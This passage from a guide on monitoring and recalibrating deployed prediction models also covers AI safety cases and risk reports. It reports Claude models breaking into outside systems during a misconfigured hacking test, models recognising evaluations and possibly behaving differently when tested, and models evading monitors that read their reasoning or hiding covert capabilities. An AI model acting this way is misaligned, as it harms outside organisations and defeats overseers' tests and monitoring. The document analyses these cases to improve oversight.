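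The largest evaluation is *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,739,666 operations over 11 years. The researchers trained random forests on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then ran the detector and the test on data from 2014 to 2023. (The detector can monitor any kind of model, although Franck and colleagues describe it as limited to logistic regression. Only its calibration curve is logistic.) The test's options were to keep the model, change the intercept, change the intercept and slope, or fit a flexible curve. Over the ten years, the mortality model needed two recalibrations, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. A yearly schedule would have updated the mortality model far more often than necessary, but would have made only one of the two updates the readmission model needed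 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

Some of these updates may have corrected errors that were there from the start rather than drift. All three models needed recalibration in 2014, the first year of monitoring, and the mortality and pneumonia models already had O:E ratios of about 0.92 in the 2013 test data.

### Five kinds of correction

Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, review ways to update a model, from changing a single number to revising it continuously. The main options, with the flexible curve from the Vanderbilt test, are these:

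| Correction | What changes | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | All log-odds move by the same amount | Scores are too high or too low overall | It can't correct scores that are too extreme |
| Intercept and slope | The log-odds also spread out or draw together | High and low scores are wrong in opposite directions | It needs more labels, and assumes a straight line on the log-odds scale |
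| Flexible curve | Each range of scores can move differently | The error has an irregular shape, and labels are plentiful | It can follow random bumps in the data |
| Refit | The model's own coefficients | The inputs now relate differently to the outcome | It needs the most data and can change the ranking |
| Continuous updating | The coefficients, a little at a time | Change is steady and outcomes arrive quickly | The model is never the same for long, so it is hard to validate |

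The earlier correction for rarer hazards, which multiplied all the odds by 0.495, lowers the intercept by 0.70. A team can correct an automated judge's scores with the same kinds of mapping. For a served model, usually only the first three corrections are available, because they need only the scores and some labels.

Several recent studies favour the simplest correction when outcomes are scarce. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that changing the intercept was more reliable than refitting when the error was mainly an overall shift and few current outcomes were available. A more recent model was not automatically better. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (2026), intercept-only and intercept-and-slope corrections both performed consistently, but the intercept-only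 correction gave less variable slopes in resampled test data.

Refitting has its own risk if people have acted on the model's predictions. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports on Akhil Vaid and colleagues' analysis of 130,000 critical care admissions. With sensitivity held at 90%, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once. The new training data can reflect what people in hospitals did about the old warnings, as in the earlier case of staff repairing hazards before an inspector arrives.

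Continuous updating avoids the sudden jumps in a patient's calculated risk that come with yearly revisions. Some versions use a "forgetting factor" to give older data less weight. With a factor of 0.99 at each monthly update, data from a year ago count about 89% as much as new data. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) lists the unsolved problems, including how much old data to discount and how to validate a model that changes with every case. The commentary also notes that ordinary refitting can produce a model that is out of date on its first day of use. If an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five years gives probabilities that suit the middle of that period.

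### How recalibration changes decisions

Suppose labels from the autumn show that the message model's scores now need a new intercept and slope:

logit p′ = 0.3 + 0.8 × logit p

Here p is the old score and p′ the new one. For an old score of 0.05, the logit is −2.94, so the new logit is 0.3 − 2.36 = −2.06, which is a probability of 0.11. Other scores change as follows:

| Old score | Old logit | New logit | New score |
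|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −2.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.11 | −2.09 | −1.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 0.89 |

The order of the messages stays the same, but if the threshold stays at 0.20, messages that used to score 0.11 now go to a person. If 60 messages a month have old scores between 0.11 and 0.20, reviewers will read 730 flagged messages a month instead of 670. If the new probabilities are right, about a quarter of the extra 60 report real hazards, so the model catches about 15 more hazards a month.

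To keep the same messages flagged, the team would have to raise the threshold to 0.31. As with the correction for rarer hazards, whether to raise it depends on why the organisation chose 0.20. If the threshold reflects the value of a person's time, it should stay at 0.20, but if it reflects the number of messages reviewers can read, it should change with the scores.

Each threshold moves by a different amount. If a second rule triggers a call to the site manager when a score reaches 0.50, under the new mapping it will apply to messages with old scores of 0.41 and above. The team therefore has to find every rule, report and program that uses the scores before it installs the new mapping. The January claim that the model catches 90% of hazards was also based on the old mapping and a threshold of 0.20, so the team has to measure the catch rate again if the set of flagged messages changes.

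### Too few hazards and too many updates

A correction based on few hazards can add more error than it removes. Suppose the team refits the intercept every month from 1,000 labelled messages, about 20 of which report hazards. Even if nothing has changed and the scores are perfectly calibrated, chance alone could move a score of 0.20 to anywhere between about 0.13 and 0.29 (a 95% range). With all 10,000 messages labelled, the range would be 0.18 to 0.23. The slope or a flexible curve would be even less stable, because the team would have to estimate more from the same labels.

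In a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method left the intercept and slope further from their targets than not updating at all when the event rate stayed constant. When the event rate rose or fell, the intercept of the model without updates moved steadily further from zero, and updating helped.

Evidence on how often to update is mixed. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies it tested. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), a model retrained weekly had a calibration intercept of 0.034, compared with 0.321 for one never updated. But in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which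 compared policies over nine yearly periods, regular recalibration reduced the average calibration error but made the error vary more from year to year.

These findings are compatible if frequent updating helps only when the real change between updates is larger than the random error in each update. An emergency department learns within hours whether it has admitted a child, and admissions are common. The message organisation finds only 20 hazards a month in its random sample, so it should wait until it has many more before refitting.

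The alternative to updating on a schedule is to update only after evidence of drift. The drift-triggered policy in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* kept calibration steadier with one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. The paper reports a 73% saving over retraining every year, but its cost figure of 12 doesn't match its unit costs. At 5 per retraining and 1 per recalibration, the total is 7.

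Waiting for more hazards also has a drawback, because the older ones may no longer be typical. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) used sample-size formulas to choose a window of the latest 2,000 Covid-19 patients. A random sample of 2,000 messages would contain only about 40 hazards.

Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, propose accepting an update only if it is better than the current model on at least one measure and no worse on any other by more than a margin set in advance. The comparison has to account for a correction looking better on the data used to fit it, for example by testing it on separate cases. They tried two procedures on a model of survival with cystic fibrosis over ten yearly updates. In one, they considered an update every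 year, and in the other, only when performance had fallen past a set trigger. Both gave better overall results than leaving the model unchanged.

### A better average and a worse subgroup

In the last two months of the cumulative-sum example, the scores predicted 200 hazards and people reported 226. An intercept change that raises the total to 226 would bring the O:E ratio back to 1. But suppose all 26 extra hazards came from vehicle messages:

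| | Expected before | Observed | O:E before | Expected after | O:E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 40 | 66 | 1.65 | 45 | 1.46 |
| Everything else | 160 | 160 | 1.00 | 181 | 0.88 |
| Total | 200 | 226 | 1.13 | 226 | 1.00 |

The correction makes the total right but leaves vehicle scores far too low and makes all the other scores too high. A separate intercept for vehicle messages would solve this if there are enough vehicle hazards to estimate it.

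Davis and colleagues looked for this effect in the surgical data by comparing Black with White patients and women with men. They recalibrated each model for the whole population, as hospitals usually do, and measured the gaps between groups every quarter. Recalibration widened some of the gaps that had been stable, narrowed others and left the rest unchanged. It closed some of the gaps that had been drifting and widened others. It affected overall performance more than it affected the gaps.

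The researchers call the study exploratory. They tested many measures without fully correcting for multiple comparisons. Only about 9% of the operations were on women, so the estimates for women are uncertain. Still, the results are a good reason to calculate the O:E ratio for each important group before and after recalibration. Small groups will need several months of data.

### Recalibrating away a real fault

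Van Calster and colleagues advise anyone who finds poor calibration to consider updating the model. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) oppose adjusting a model before finding out why its probabilities are wrong, and they quote this advice as an example.

Their main example is a model from Hospital A that predicts cancer recurrence. It gives poor probabilities at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, a version recalibrated for Hospital B will do worse than the original almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated version will soon be wrong even at Hospital B. The recalibrated version is a clear improvement only if Hospital B's method is the more common one.

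They also give real cases in which the cause pointed to a different remedy. One prostate cancer model was built on data from a trial that recorded every participant's family history. Ordinary clinical records might mention a relative's cancer only if it was aggressive or developed at a young age, so a recorded family history is a stronger warning there. Raising everyone's predicted risk by the same amount would correct the average but still underestimate the risk for patients with a family history.

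The message model could have a similar problem. When the mail server in the earlier example cut messages short, many real hazards got low scores. Recalibrating the model would raise those scores and bring the O:E ratio back to 1, but it couldn't restore the missing text. To catch as many hazards as before, reviewers would have to read many more harmless messages. Once someone repaired the server, the recalibrated scores would be too high.

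Faults like this may be common. *Validation is not enough* found that worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which inputs were available than with changes in the patients. These associations don't establish cause, but input problems are quick to check for, so it makes sense to look for them before fitting a correction.

Hazards can also exceed the expected number because conditions have changed. If a site has stopped maintaining its vehicles, 226 hazards instead of the expected 200 indicate a problem at the site. Recalibrating would raise the prediction to 226, return the cumulative-sum chart to zero, and make the extra 26 hazards look normal. An organisation that uses the expected number to judge its sites should keep the old mapping for that purpose, even if it uses a new one to decide which messages people read.

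People keep making decisions with the wrong probabilities while the team investigates. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a complete explanation often can't be found, but argue that even a partial one leads to better corrections. If the scores are badly wrong and the cause is still unclear, the team could temporarily lower the flagging threshold so that fewer hazards go unread, and leave the mapping unchanged until it knows more.

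## Testing the assumptions behind a claim

When a team recalibrates, it fits the new mapping to its labels, so any false assumption behind the labels carries over. Suppose January's reviewers never read messages scoring below 0.02 because they assumed that none of them reported a hazard. If 40 of them did, there were 240 hazards that month instead of 200, and the model caught 75% of them (180 of 240). Recalibrating on the same labels would make the predicted total match the 200 recorded hazards, giving an O:E ratio of 1, but the other 40 would still be missing. To find the error, somebody has to read a sample of the low-scoring messages.

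### Premises that were never true and premises that expired

If a premise was false from the start, every earlier use of the claim loses its support. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a recent case. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with filters to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the problem did not appear in the usual records.

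Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms. In August the company issued a new rating and also corrected its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It is right to correct an earlier rating that rested on a premise that was never true, because people may have relied on that rating in the meantime.

The company also had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors and staff had typed during the 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, because staff read only 92.

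Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a retrospective review can itself rest on a false assumption. In tests of hacking ability built by an outside partner, the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and in four incidents they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have got online. This search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. The second search scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The second search was better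 designed because it didn't depend on knowing in advance which tests had gone online.

When a premise stops being true, earlier uses of the claim remain sound, but the team needs to know when that happened. Usually it knows only when a check last confirmed the premise and when a check first contradicted it. All results from between those two checks are in doubt.

Some expiry conditions can be written in advance. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which assessed Claude Opus 4, ends with the conditions under which its argument would also cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so nobody could properly cite the report as evidence about those two.

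### Writing assumptions so that they can fail

"The messages are typical" is a poor entry in a list of assumptions because no particular observation would contradict it. A useful entry names the observation, the person who looks for it and the consequence of finding it. For the message model, part of the list might look like this:

| Premise | Claims that rest on it | What would contradict it | Who looks, and how often | What happens then |
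|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the messages | The 90% catch rate and the use of anchor results | A sender says that an AI assistant wrote a hazard report | Reviewers, monthly | Replace the 90% with a range and test assistant-written reports |
| Low-scoring messages contain almost no hazards | The count of 200, and therefore the 90% | Two or more hazards in 500 random messages scoring below 0.05 | Reviewers, every three months | Read a larger sample and recalculate the catch rate |
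| Every message reaches the model complete | All claims about performance in use | Message counts or lengths differ between the mail server and the model | An engineer, with a daily automatic check | Repair the fault and score the messages again |
| Reviewers label without seeing the model's scores | The catch rate | The access log shows that a reviewer opened a score first | The head of safety, monthly | Have someone else label those messages |

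The full list, kept with the baseline record, should also include the assumption that the provider's model name still refers to the model the team tested.

A check must not depend on the thing it is checking. To find out whether senders use AI assistants to write their messages, the team should ask the senders of hazard reports found in the random sample of 1,000 messages a month, which contains about 20 such reports. Asking only when a flagged message turns out to report a real hazard would be more convenient, but if the model missed every report written by an assistant, all the senders asked would have written their own messages, and the premise would seem to hold. If assistants wrote a tenth of hazard reports, the team would have an 88% chance of finding at least one among the 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰).

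### Safety cases and performance indicators

Engineers in other industries already write down arguments in this way. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence or an explicit assumption supports each one. The UK has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people.

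A safety case written before a system goes into use can go out of date. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, addresses this with safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. For example, a safety case might depend on the vehicle almost never passing within a metre of a cyclist. If the vehicle passes that close more often than the threshold allows, the safety case has a fault, even if nobody has been hurt. Counting only crashes would reveal the same fault much later.

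Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose applying this to advanced AI models. Their system would link indicators to the claims that depend on them, so that developers could see which parts of the argument to revise after a breach. They demonstrate it on a template for a safety case about hacking ability. The demonstration shows how the links would work, but not whether developers would respond to a breach in time.

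Developers had begun to use such arguments by 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, and a list of limitations includes several of the premises that could be wrong.

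### When AI assistants write the messages

In the message example, suppose the monthly check shows that AI assistants now write the messages reporting half of the hazards. January's 90% came from messages written by people, so it is evidence about only the other half. If the model still catches 90% of those, the overall rate depends on how it handles the new kind:

| | Hazards | Caught if the model misses all assistant-written reports | Caught if it does equally well on both | Caught if it misses none of the assistant-written reports |
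|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Written by assistants | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 90 (45%) | 180 (90%) | 190 (95%) |

Until somebody tests the assistant-written reports, the claim should read "between 45% and 95%". Neither extreme is likely, but any figure in between would be a guess, because there is no evidence on half of the hazards. The range includes rates far below the team's 80% threshold for investigating, so the team should respond as it would to a bad result.

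One test is to have common AI assistants rewrite the 100 anchor hazards without changing the facts, then score both versions. If the model catches 90 of the originals and 70 of the rewritten ones, the new style of writing is probably a problem. The test takes an afternoon and needs no new labels, although somebody should check that the rewriting hasn't removed the hazard. It can't reproduce every change, because people with an assistant may also report things they wouldn't have bothered to before, or leave out details that the assistant then fills in.

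To estimate the actual catch rate, the team needs real cases. Suppose reviewers label 4,000 random messages and find 40 hazards reported by assistants, of which the model caught 30. Its catch rate for assistant reports is then 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 87%, and the overall catch rate is about 82%. If the team treats the 90% rate for people's own messages as exact, the range for the overall rate narrows to between 74% and 89%, which rules out the worst case but not a rate below 80%.

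Recalibrating the scores for all messages together at this point could make the total right but leave the scores wrong for both kinds of message, as in the earlier example of vehicle hazards. The total would also become wrong again as soon as more people began using assistants. A separate mapping for each kind would work, but only if the team can tell which messages assistants wrote.

### Limited capability as a reason for low risk

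Some premises weaken predictably, such as the premise that a model's capabilities are limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

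A more capable model can make that reason obsolete without any safeguard failing. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that AI agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

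Testing each new model's capabilities is the natural way to monitor this premise, but the tests are becoming less informative. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report on an unreleased model, in which Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once models get nearly everything right, a slightly better model and a much better one receive almost the same score. A premise that depends on such a test can become false without anyone noticing, so it should expire when the test stops distinguishing models, unless a harder test replaces it.

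Outsiders often can't test these assumptions themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, notes that Anthropic's assessment relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

Several claims can also rest on the same premise. The first claim in Anthropic's misalignment argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, calls this the most important claim because many later claims rely on the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that there is little of it.

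How good that evidence is depends on the chance of detecting misconduct. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned before anyone looks. If monitoring would detect this 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

If the model can hide well enough that monitoring would catch it only 20% of the time, the same clean record lowers the chance only to about 8%. More months of clean records from the same monitoring would add little, because a model that can evade it once can probably do so again. A better check is to instruct a model to misbehave covertly in a controlled test and count how often the monitoring catches it. Anthropic puts the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first in its list of limitations.

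### Tests that models recognise

People who run safety tests usually assume that a model behaves the same way when it recognises a test as it does in ordinary use. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when someone was testing it. Rao and colleagues note that such findings raise the suspicion that models act differently under test conditions. Recognition alone doesn't prove this, because a model might recognise a test and behave no differently.

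If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the effect on the result can be large. Suppose a model recognises 60 of 100 tests and breaks a rule in none of those, but in five of the other 40. The measured failure rate is 5%, while the rate in ordinary use could be 12.5% (5 of 40). If its successor recognises 80 of the tests and is otherwise the same, it will break the rule in two or three of the remaining 20, so the measured rate will fall by about half even though the model is no safer.

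OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary of its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The arithmetic above supports him if the newer model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the scores alone can't show whether it does. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

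An evaluator can compare how a model behaves in tests it identified as tests with how it behaves in the others. This works only when the model gives some sign that it recognised a test, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra often recognised evaluations without saying so. Many such checks also assume that a model's visible reasoning shows what it will do and why. That assumption is becoming less reliable as models get better at evading monitors that read their reasoning. Comparing test results with a sample of real use avoids both problems if people can recognise failures and if failures are common enough to appear in the sample.

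### A test that may have missed the safeguards

Another common assumption is that the tested system has the same safeguards as the one people use. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which voters don't normally use.

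If so, part of the test measured a different configuration from the one most voters would use. That would remove the support for the claim about Claude without showing that the claim was false. The nonprofit that commissioned the test said it had got similar results on the web interface. This is the right kind of reply because it addresses the disputed premise directly. A full answer would give the error rate for each interface on the same questions.

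### Whether anyone can list every assumption

One objection to listing assumptions is that people list only the ones they have thought of, and the damage comes from the others. Anthropic's missing filters support this objection. Checking the listed risks in February would not have found the gap, because the report had left out the contractor platforms altogether. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. Its argument that it has considered enough ways for misalignment to cause harm has the same weakness. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this argument as unsatisfying and as amounting to the company having tried its best to think of such ways. A complete list of assumptions would also never end, because every check has assumptions of its own.

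One reply is to measure the outcome as well as the premises. If the team labels random messages each month, it will see a large enough fall in the catch rate whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. This works well for the message model, because hazards occur every month and the team can count the missed ones. It can't work for claims about catastrophes, because nobody can wait for several of them to estimate a rate. The objection is therefore most serious for those claims, and a lack of alarms from the list is poor evidence that they are true.

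Another reply is to involve people who don't share the authors' assumptions. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work. While preparing material for METR, the company found the transcripts that its first search for internet access had missed. It also gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the draft August report. According to The Next Web, Claude pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, as it acknowledged, but its criticism went against its developer's interest, and staff could check it against the records.

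An organisation can also leave a margin for what it hasn't thought of. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, but repeated surprises are a good reason to increase it.

Monitoring too many premises can produce so many false alarms that people may stop investigating them. If a team checks 40 premises every month and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm in more than half of all months (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%). The team should start with the premises that would change a decision if they were false. For the message model, the premise that people write the messages qualifies, because without it the catch rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%.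 A premise that could move the rate by only one point can wait for the annual review.

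## Documenting a recalibration so that a reviewer can follow it

Suppose the message model's catch rate was 90% in January and 87% in October. Those two figures are consistent with either a small decline or a fall to 82% followed by a recalibration that recovered five points. Once a team installs a new mapping, every later result includes its effect, so the team has to record how the old mapping was performing before replacing it. Metrologists face the same problem when they adjust an instrument, and their rules for documenting an adjustment need few changes to work for AI.

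### Readings before and after an adjustment

Technicians call an instrument's readings before an adjustment "as found" and its readings afterwards "as left". Inst Tools' *As-found and as-left Documentation during Calibration* recommends documenting both. Even an instrument that drifts steadily looks accurate to a reviewer who sees only its as-left readings.

NIST's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for Calibration Certificate Preparation* (2019) requires laboratories to report results from before and after any repair or adjustment. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires both only "if available", according to a NIST summary (2018). The exception makes sense for an instrument that arrives too broken to give a reading. It rarely applies to a new mapping, because the team can apply the old mapping to saved scores at any time, but it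 can apply to a model served by a provider, who may withdraw the old version before anyone has tested it on recent cases.

Instruments that adjust themselves are the closest match to a model with automatic recalibration, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a rule for recording their adjustments. Under *Appendix F to Part 60* (2019), plants that monitor their own gas emissions must check the monitors for drift every day. A monitor that corrects itself must record either the unadjusted reading before it resets or the amount of the adjustment. CustomsMobile, which republishes US regulations, still listed this requirement in August 2026.

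For the message model, the as-found result is the old mapping's performance on recent labelled messages, and the as-left result is the new mapping's performance on the same messages. None of these messages should have been used to fit the new mapping.

NIST also allows a laboratory to amend an issued certificate only through a further document labelled as an amendment, and requires a replacement certificate to refer to the original. An AI team can do the same by leaving January's report unchanged and issuing a dated amendment that cites it. Anyone who relied on the 90% can then find both the original claim and the correction.

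### Looking back at earlier results

An as-found reading outside the permitted limits also casts doubt on past work. *As-Found*, from In Compliance Magazine, explains that an instrument with such a reading may have been inaccurate at some point since its previous calibration. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires a laboratory to analyse the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, to notify customers and recall work, according to the clause text in *Nonconforming Work*.

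NATA, Australia's accreditation body for laboratories, describes the steps in *Meeting test method requirements for equipment out of calibration* (2021). The laboratory stops issuing reports that depend on the equipment, recalibrates or replaces it, and works out how far the error could have changed the results. If the error would have changed them, the laboratory withdraws every report since the date of the calibration report. If the effect is minimal, it still has to reissue those reports with details of the fault. This second rule is stricter than many AI teams would expect, but it lets customers judge whether the effect is minimal for their purposes.

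NATA also covers instruments that a laboratory used outside the range it had calibrated. Its example is a force sensor calibrated from 5 to 50 kilonewtons but used from 0.5. The laboratory calibrates the missing range and then chooses between three responses:

- If the sensor passes and had also passed in that range at an earlier calibration, the results are probably satisfactory.
- If it passes but nobody had calibrated that range before, the laboratory reissues the reports and discloses the gap.
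- If it fails, the laboratory withdraws the reports that relied on that range.

The same kind of gap exists if the team tested a message model only on text but used it on photographs with short captions. Even if a later test on photographs goes well, the team should still amend its earlier reports, because when it wrote them it had no evidence that their claims held for photographs.

The rules differ on how far back to go after finding a fault. If a daily check finds an emissions monitor more than four times outside its drift limit, EPA treats the monitor as out of control from the previous day's check. If a quarterly audit finds the fault, EPA treats the monitor as out of control only from that audit, whereas NATA would go back to the last calibration report. NATA's approach is safer for AI because a served model can change the day after a successful check.

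EPA's treatment of the affected period is also worth copying. The plant keeps the readings from that period on file but can't use them to show that it complied with emission limits. If an audit finds the monitor out of control, the plant must report both that audit and the one that shows the repair worked.

### A completed correction record

Suppose the organisation halves its maintenance visits from 1 August so that, as in the earlier example of the lift, the same messages more often concern real hazards. By autumn the model's scores are too low, and the team fits the new intercept and slope described earlier. Its record might look like this:

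| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The cumulative-sum chart passed its limit of 4 on 2 September, when the team added August's count. July's count was normal. |
| Evidence | Reviewers' labels for all 10,000 messages in September (to fit the mapping) and all 10,000 in October (to test it) |
| Causes ruled out | Model: anchor results match January's within ordinary variation. Judge: it finds the same 200 hazards in January's messages. Definition: reviewers give the anchors the same labels as before. Lost text: message counts and lengths match the mail server's. |
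| Probable cause | Fewer maintenance visits since 1 August. The team told the head of safety on 9 September. |
| Old mapping | The model's own score, p. The team keeps it for comparing sites. |
| New mapping | logit p′ = 0.3 + 0.8 × logit p |
| Thresholds | Review by a person: stays at 0.20, because it reflects the value of a person's time. Call to the site manager: moves from 0.50 to 0.57, so that the same messages trigger it. |
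| Results under both versions | See the table of October's messages |
| Subgroup effects | Scores for warehouses are still too low. The team will check them again in March. |
| Look-back | Reviewers read 120 messages from August and November that the new mapping would have flagged. They found 29 hazards, 8 of them still unrepaired. |
| Approval | Head of safety, 30 November. New mapping in use from 1 December. |
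| Claims that lapse | From 1 August: "catches 90% of hazards" and "27% of flagged messages concern real hazards" |
| Claims that replace them | From 1 December: 87% (95% confidence interval 82% to 90%) and 36%, both measured on October's messages |

These are the results for October's messages:

| | Old mapping | New mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards expected | 200 | 303 |
| Hazards found | 300 | 300 |
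| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| The same ratio for warehouses | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| The same ratio for other sites | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| Flagged messages | 670 | 730 |
| Hazards caught | 245 | 260 |
| Catch rate | 82% | 87% |

The as-found catch rate of 82% was still above the team's 80% threshold for investigating, so the team would have missed the problem if it had monitored only the catch rate. The new mapping catches 15 more hazards only because reviewers read 60 more messages.

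The look-back covers only August and November because reviewers had already read everything from September and October. About 40 hazards a month score too low for even the new mapping to flag, so some 80 are probably still among the other 18,540 messages from August and November. Reading just the 180 messages that scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on the old scale would find about 26 of them. Whoever approves the record should see these figures, because the decision to stop reading leaves real hazards undetected.

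In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) suggests further entries for AI agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools. These include a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the old and new configurations, how much use the new version had during its trial, any alerts, and the reason for any return to the old version. Lonkar also separates updates that failed from updates with inconclusive results. The team keeps the old version in both cases, but only a failure is evidence that the update was bad. Logging both would show a reviewer how many mappings the team tried before it found one that passed.

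### Running the old and new versions side by side

In parallel running, both versions process the same cases for a time. People act on one version's outputs while the team stores the other's for comparison, an arrangement engineers call shadow mode. A new mapping costs almost nothing to run this way because both scores come from a single model output, but with a new model the team must pay to run two models at once.

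The team can also give the new version a small share of real cases. Lonkar considers this enough for an agent that only summarises documents, but recommends shadow mode or human approval for one that can change records, because restoring the old version doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The new version must stay fixed during the trial, or the team will approve something it hasn't tested.

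METR's 2026 revision of its time-horizon measure is a good example of how to publish the comparison. The measure describes how long a task a model can complete, in terms of how long the task takes people. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

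METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed two things at once. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the tests moved from METR's own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR published old and new estimates together, including these:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
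| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

To separate the effect of changing the tasks from the effect of changing the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the software made little difference to the three models METR tested. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation explained most of the revision.

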